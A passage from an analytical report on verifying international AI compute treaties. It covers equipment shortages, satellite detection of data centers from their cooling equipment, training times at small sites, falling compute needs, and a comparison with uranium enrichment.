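| Hitachi Energy's new Mississippi transformer plant starts production | 2029 |
| US shortage of generator transformers falls to 140 units, from over 700 in 2025 | 2030 |
| World turbine capacity reaches 102 GW a year, from about 67 GW | 2030 |
| Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, on an optimistic assumption | 2030 |
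| GE Vernova delivers the turbines that customers were reserving in mid-2026 | 2031 |
| Tamper-resistant meters inside chips could be widespread | Late 2031 to 2034 |

The dates suggest that the shortage will ease at about the time chip tracking might start to fail. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* forecasts that the shortage of generator transformers, which connect power plants to the grid, will ease because of new factories and weaker support for renewable energy. Wood Mackenzie also expects turbine orders to peak in 2026.

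Hitachi Energy planned to start building its Mississippi plant in late 2026 and begin production in 2029 (Kowalski 2026, *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*). The plant will make transformers of 10 to 160 MVA. That range covers data centers of both 15 MW and 100 MW, so the new supply would help the buyers that inspectors worry about. If such a plant takes about three years to go from the start of construction to production, the industry has time for another round of expansion before chip diffusion becomes serious.

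Yao and Dvorkin, however, forecast that the US shortage will grow until 2030. Manufacturers may also build less than buyers want because they remember what happened after earlier booms. RMI calls their investment so far relatively cautious and expects supply to fall short in 2030 even with the announced factories. A fast-growing AI industry could use up all the new capacity.

An agreement that limited AI could itself create a surplus of transformers and turbines, which would make the agreement easier to evade. Data centers cause much of the expected shortage, so slowing their construction would free up equipment for everyone else. Canceled projects might also put nearly new equipment on the used market. After the American gas turbine boom collapsed in the early 2000s, buyers resold some of the machines they no longer needed.

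The shortage is also mostly American, and China may never have had much scarcity for a treaty to use. On balance, negotiators shouldn't count on long lead times in the 2030s, though turbines might still be scarce early in the decade.

### Whether verification needs a shortage

Verification depends mainly on seeing who buys the equipment, rather than on being able to withhold it, so it can work even when supply is plentiful. For example, a supplier's report of selling equipment on the IAEA's export list can reveal an undeclared nuclear facility even if that equipment isn't scarce.

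Scarcity gives inspectors a longer warning and lets sellers insist on conditions before they ship. When few spare machines are available, an owner would also find it harder to explain why an expensive transformer was sitting in storage.

But scarcity also makes the records less complete, because buyers in a hurry turn to brokers and repair shops that a register might not cover. The tight market led Crusoe to use overhauled aircraft engines and xAI to use trailer-mounted turbines. If new turbines were available within a year, fewer commercial buyers would need such sources, so those who still used them would look more suspicious.

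If the shortage ended, inspectors would mainly have less time to investigate purchases and need more staff. They would still have months to ask about a transformer that took a year to arrive, but they might have only weeks for a standard unit from a distributor's warehouse. More sales would also produce more false alarms. If sales doubled in the earlier screening example and the number of undeclared sites stayed at five, the agency would have to investigate about 400 false alarms instead of 200 to find the same four sites.

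The case for tracking equipment therefore doesn't depend on the shortage, but there is reason to start soon because untracked equipment accumulates. If governments waited until the start of 2032 to create a register, it could miss more than 300 GW of turbines built in the previous five years and already in service or storage.

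## How small a facility can be and still be noticed

Equipment records and satellite images work best on big sites. Smaller facilities buy more ordinary equipment and look more like ordinary buildings from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten compared data centers with 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents to find the size at which detection fails. Their rule of thumb puts the power use of these data centers at about 10 MW, 1 MW and 100 kW respectively, which is a little low for actual H100s.

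### Three sizes of data center

| | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 100 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or a concrete pad | Two to six indoor cooling units with outdoor condensers |
| US commercial buildings with the same kind of equipment | 43% of those above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest | 3% | 43% |
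| Data centers at least this large, worldwide | 335 to 1,325 | About 1,325 to 30,000 | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| Other steady electricity users of similar size | Cryptocurrency mines, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital campuses | Hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses | Millions of businesses in the United States alone |

A 10 MW data center can fit in a building of 2,000 m², about 45 meters on a side. It gives off 5 kW of heat per square meter of floor, hundreds of times as much as a typical office. A row of tall cooling towers is unusual beside such a small building, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider it the best visual clue at this size. The towers have to be large for the clue to work, because many ordinary buildings have small ones. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, and even if only 3% have cooling towers, that is more than 150,000 buildings, most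 with only a small tower on the roof.

The data center counts in the table come from *Compute at Scale*, a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. They thought their figure for sites above 10 MW was probably too low because it missed many company-owned and Chinese sites. Developers have also built many more sites since then.

At 1 MW, vendors' standard designs use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These are long boxes with fans on top, and hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices have them too. The site would need only one transformer of about 1.5 MVA, a common size that factories make in large numbers for shops and office buildings.

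A 100 kW data center fits inside a 12-meter shipping container. Its outdoor condensers look like those of any air-conditioned business, and its electricity use resembles that of a shop with a lot of refrigeration. Koopmanschap and Barten find no external feature that would distinguish it.

Other sensors mostly help confirm a suspicion. Aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimeters across, but only on the outside of the building. Instruments on the ground can pick up vibrations from compressors and fans, even from an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby.

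Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them. If a state did try, inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Spreading training over several sites makes it even harder to detect by size.

### Clymer's satellite test

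The 10 MW limit is based mainly on one experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published *Data Center Classifier*, a program that uses satellite images to classify whether a building is a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it correctly identified every tested site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

Four sites are too few to show that small data centers are undetectable. A program that recognized half of all small sites would miss all four one time in sixteen. The sample also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range.

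The result for larger sites is hard to judge too, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many there were. If there were ten, a program that recognized only 80% of large sites would have had about an 11% chance of recognizing all ten. They acknowledge that the limit depends on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

Recognizing a known data center in a picture is also easier than searching a country for unknown ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of commercial images at $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, imaging all of China once would cost about $144 million. A government could afford that, and could spend less by imaging only built-up areas. Someone would then have to check every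 building the program flagged, and even a low false-alarm rate would produce a long list.

Free satellite images are of little help with small sites. Pixels in images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are at best 10 meters across, so a 2,000 m² building covers only about 20 of them. That may be enough to notice a new building, but not to see what is on its roof.

The federation limited its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack a clear visual signature. This cutoff is more cautious than 10 MW, but the federation chose it to define the study and did not test smaller sites. 10 MW is a reasonable estimate of the smallest noticeable size for a building designed as a data center, though it may be too low for a converted building.

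### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Once analysts have found a data center, they can estimate its power from the cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI identifies the type of equipment, counts the units and the fans on each one, and measures the fans. Cooling towers have fans several feet across, which are easy to see in a good satellite image. The fans on air-cooled chillers are smaller, and the Federation of American Scientists says they usually show up clearly only when each pixel covers less than 30 centimeters.

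Epoch AI then estimates how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model that it built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas convert the result to power:

computing power in MW = heat capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power in MW = computing power in MW × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling equipment must also remove. Peak PUE is the site's PUE at maximum power.

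At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which by a standard industry conversion equals 211.7 MW, within 1% of the model's figure.

Most estimates are less accurate. The product specifications suggest that a unit's capacity could be anywhere from half to double the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. When Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so errors may be larger at new sites. Further analysis by Epoch AI suggests that 80% of estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 10 MW, that means a range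 of about 7 to 14 MW, if the method works as well on small sites as on the large ones Epoch AI usually studies.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause much bigger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers are a different problem, because they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI doesn't cover them in its model, though it expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

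Images can also show that a site is about to open or is already running. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* reports that workers at the Lake Mariner site in New York state installed 17 cooling units on the roof of a building before finishing its walls. At another site, described in Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, analysts judged from colored smudges on the cooling tower fans that a building was operating. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a fan leaves colored traces only when it is spinning.

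### How long a small site needs to break a limit

Whether a 10 MW detection limit is good enough depends on how much training a site can do below it. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and uses 40% of that capacity. It performs 4 × 10^18 useful operations per second:

training time = total operations / (number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4)

| Chips | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
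|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 H100s | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |

These times are based on 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast. If the chips stayed equally busy, all the times would halve.

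Satellite searches therefore can't reliably detect violations of the strictest proposed ceiling, 10^24 operations. A site with 100 H100s could exceed it in less than ten months while looking like an ordinary air-conditioned business. To exceed 10^26, a violator would need a site near the 10 MW limit and most of a year, which would give inspectors a fair chance of finding it in time if the state wasn't hiding it well. Exceeding 10^27 in a reasonable time would take a much larger and more visible site.

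Scher and colleagues' November 2025 draft would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times smaller than the 10,000-chip site. Sixteen H100s fill two servers and would take five years to reach 10^24 operations. The draft's lower limits on training better explain why the threshold is so small. It would monitor training runs above 10^22 operations, which 16 H100s would pass in 18 days, and ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 operations, which they would reach in about six months. Inspectors could not detect a cluster that small from its cooling equipment or electricity bill, so they would have to know where the chips were.

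Even the loosest proposals call for oversight of fairly small sites. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the two with the highest ceilings would require licenses for clusters above 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second, or only about 50 and 500 H100s at 8-bit precision. Their outright bans start at about 5,000 and 50,000 H100s, which is near or above the smallest size that satellites might find. A treaty could therefore use power and cooling equipment to help enforce the bans, but this equipment would be little help in enforcing the licensing rules.

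### More computation from each megawatt

Newer chips fit more computation into the same building. The table compares Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia with three American sites that Epoch AI has studied, including the one covered in *Google Omaha*. The power figures cover only computing equipment.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Computing power | H100-equivalents per MW | Needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents |
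|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | 170 MW | 480 | 21 MW |
| Google, Omaha, September 2026 | 199,000 | 237 MW | 840 | 12 MW |
| CoreWeave, Chester, Virginia | 88,000 | 82 MW | 1,070 | 9 MW |
| Fluidstack, Lake Mariner, New York | 20,000 | 16 MW | 1,250 | 8 MW |
| Google, Omaha, projected for the third quarter of 2028 | 904,000 | 395 MW | 2,290 | 4 MW |

Google's site is projected to do 2.7 times as much computation per megawatt as it does now. With chips that efficient, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 4 MW. Cooling towers usually don't make economic sense at so low a power, so a facility of this size might lack the towers that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on as a clue.

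The uncertainty about chips is also larger than the uncertainty about power. If an analyst estimated from the cooling equipment that a site had 10 MW of power for computing, the real figure would probably be between 7 and 14 MW. A 7 MW site with Huawei's chips would have about 3,400 H100-equivalents, while a 14 MW site with the chips that Google may have in 2028 would have about 32,000. The first site would take more than two years to reach 10^26 operations, and the second about three months.

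### Less computation for the same model

Better training methods lower the limit faster than better chips do. A developer who finds a more efficient algorithm or better data can train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says nearly all the evidence suggests that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more.

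The exact rate at which the compute needed to reach a given ability falls is hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that it falls about sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues also directly compared models of similar ability from different years and found annual reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but they had little data and considered this method quite unreliable.

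The next table shows what a sixfold annual improvement would do to a model that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 10,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 290 days | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 48 days | 1,700 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 days | 280 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 32 hours | 46 |

At this rate, a violator who needs a conspicuous building today could use something the size of a shipping container within three years. The result depends heavily on the rate. If the necessary compute only halved each year, the violator would still need 1,250 H100s after three years, but if it fell tenfold each year, they would need just 10. Nobody knows whether these improvements will continue at this pace, especially under a treaty that restricted research.

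Frontier developers already need less compute than many outsiders assumed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably fewer. Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

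By the earlier calculation, the final training run for many of 2026's leading models would have fit in a building at or below the satellite detection limit. That was probably not true of all the work needed to design them.

Regulators may respond by lowering their thresholds. California's and New York's AI laws set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A domestic regulator can enforce the lower threshold by asking known companies about their training runs. An inspector looking for unknown sites would have a harder job, because 10,000 H100s could exceed that threshold in a month.

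The disclosure prompted a debate about AI treaties on the forum LessWrong. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The post's example was Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. Publishing would be safe as long as inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use the advances. If a small, unmonitored cluster could use them, publishing would help violators catch up.

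### What happened with uranium enrichment

Uranium enrichment has already become too efficient for nuclear inspectors to find by its power use. Enrichment separates the uranium isotope used in bombs from the far more common one. The early method, gaseous diffusion, needed enormous compressors to pump uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, while the more efficient centrifuges spin the gas.

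Engineers measure uranium enrichment in separative work units, and enriching enough for one simple bomb takes around 5,000 of them. A diffusion plant used roughly 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit, and a modern centrifuge plant uses about 50. Doing that much enrichment over a year by diffusion takes an average of 1.4 MW, but diffusion plants were impractical to build on a small scale, and the one Charles Reeves studied in the Urals received about 1,000 MW. A centrifuge plant needs an average of 29 kW for the same amount of enrichment, about as much as 18 H100s with their cooling.

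After this change, analysts could no longer expect a secret enrichment plant to stand out on the grid. Governments instead relied more on intelligence and on export controls for specialized parts such as rotors. Iran's enrichment site at Fordow, built inside a mountain, became public in 2009 after Western intelligence agencies discovered it.

In AI, the closest equivalents of centrifuge rotors are the chips, followed by cold plates and other liquid-cooling parts made for them. Transformers are more like an enrichment plant's general power supply. The nuclear precedent suggests that as AI becomes more efficient, verifiers should pay more attention to specialized parts and less to total power. The spread of chips would make this harder, because inspectors could no longer track the most specialized part.

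The comparison probably understates the difficulty for AI. Switching to centrifuges cut electricity use about fiftyfold, but it was a single change that took decades to spread. If the compute needed for a given model fell sixfold a year, it would fall fiftyfold in just over two years. Nuclear inspectors can also find tiny particles of enriched uranium on surfaces, whatever the plant's size, but a trained model leaves no such residue.

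### The most capable systems may still need large sites

As each model comes to need less compute, leading developers can use the savings to train more capable models, so they may not move to small data centers. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. By Epoch AI's cost model, a site with 10 MW of computing power costs about $380 million, so that quarter's spending could pay for about 26 of them.

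Much of this money goes to things other than the final training run. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need large amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A secret project with 10,000 chips might be able to train a model with a known method but struggle to develop a better one.

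Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Kaplan was describing most of the Claude models, not necessarily the largest. Nesov guesses that Fable 5, one of the strongest, took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. New methods might have cut that to 10^26 by late 2026, though a more capable successor would need more. Nesov guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for the next generation. If these guesses are right, 10,000 H100s would need about 2.4 years for the original Fable 5 run and 12 years for the next-generation model. These are one forum user's estimates, but they are consistent with what Anthropic has disclosed.

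If the danger comes mainly from systems more advanced than any that exist today, a violator may well need a site much larger than 10 MW. Satellites and equipment records would have a good chance of revealing such a site, at least for the first few years. The argument is weaker for a treaty that bans everything above a fixed level of ability, because the site needed to reach that level keeps shrinking.

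How quickly the required site shrinks would depend partly on the treaty. Companies discover better training methods by running many experiments, and strict limits on compute would leave them fewer chips to experiment with. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether restrictions on research could slow the shrinkage further. Such restrictions would be hard to verify, since a researcher can test some ideas on a handful of chips. But if they cut the annual improvement from sixfold to twofold, the 10,000-chip site would take almost seven years to shrink to 100 chips, instead of about two and a half.
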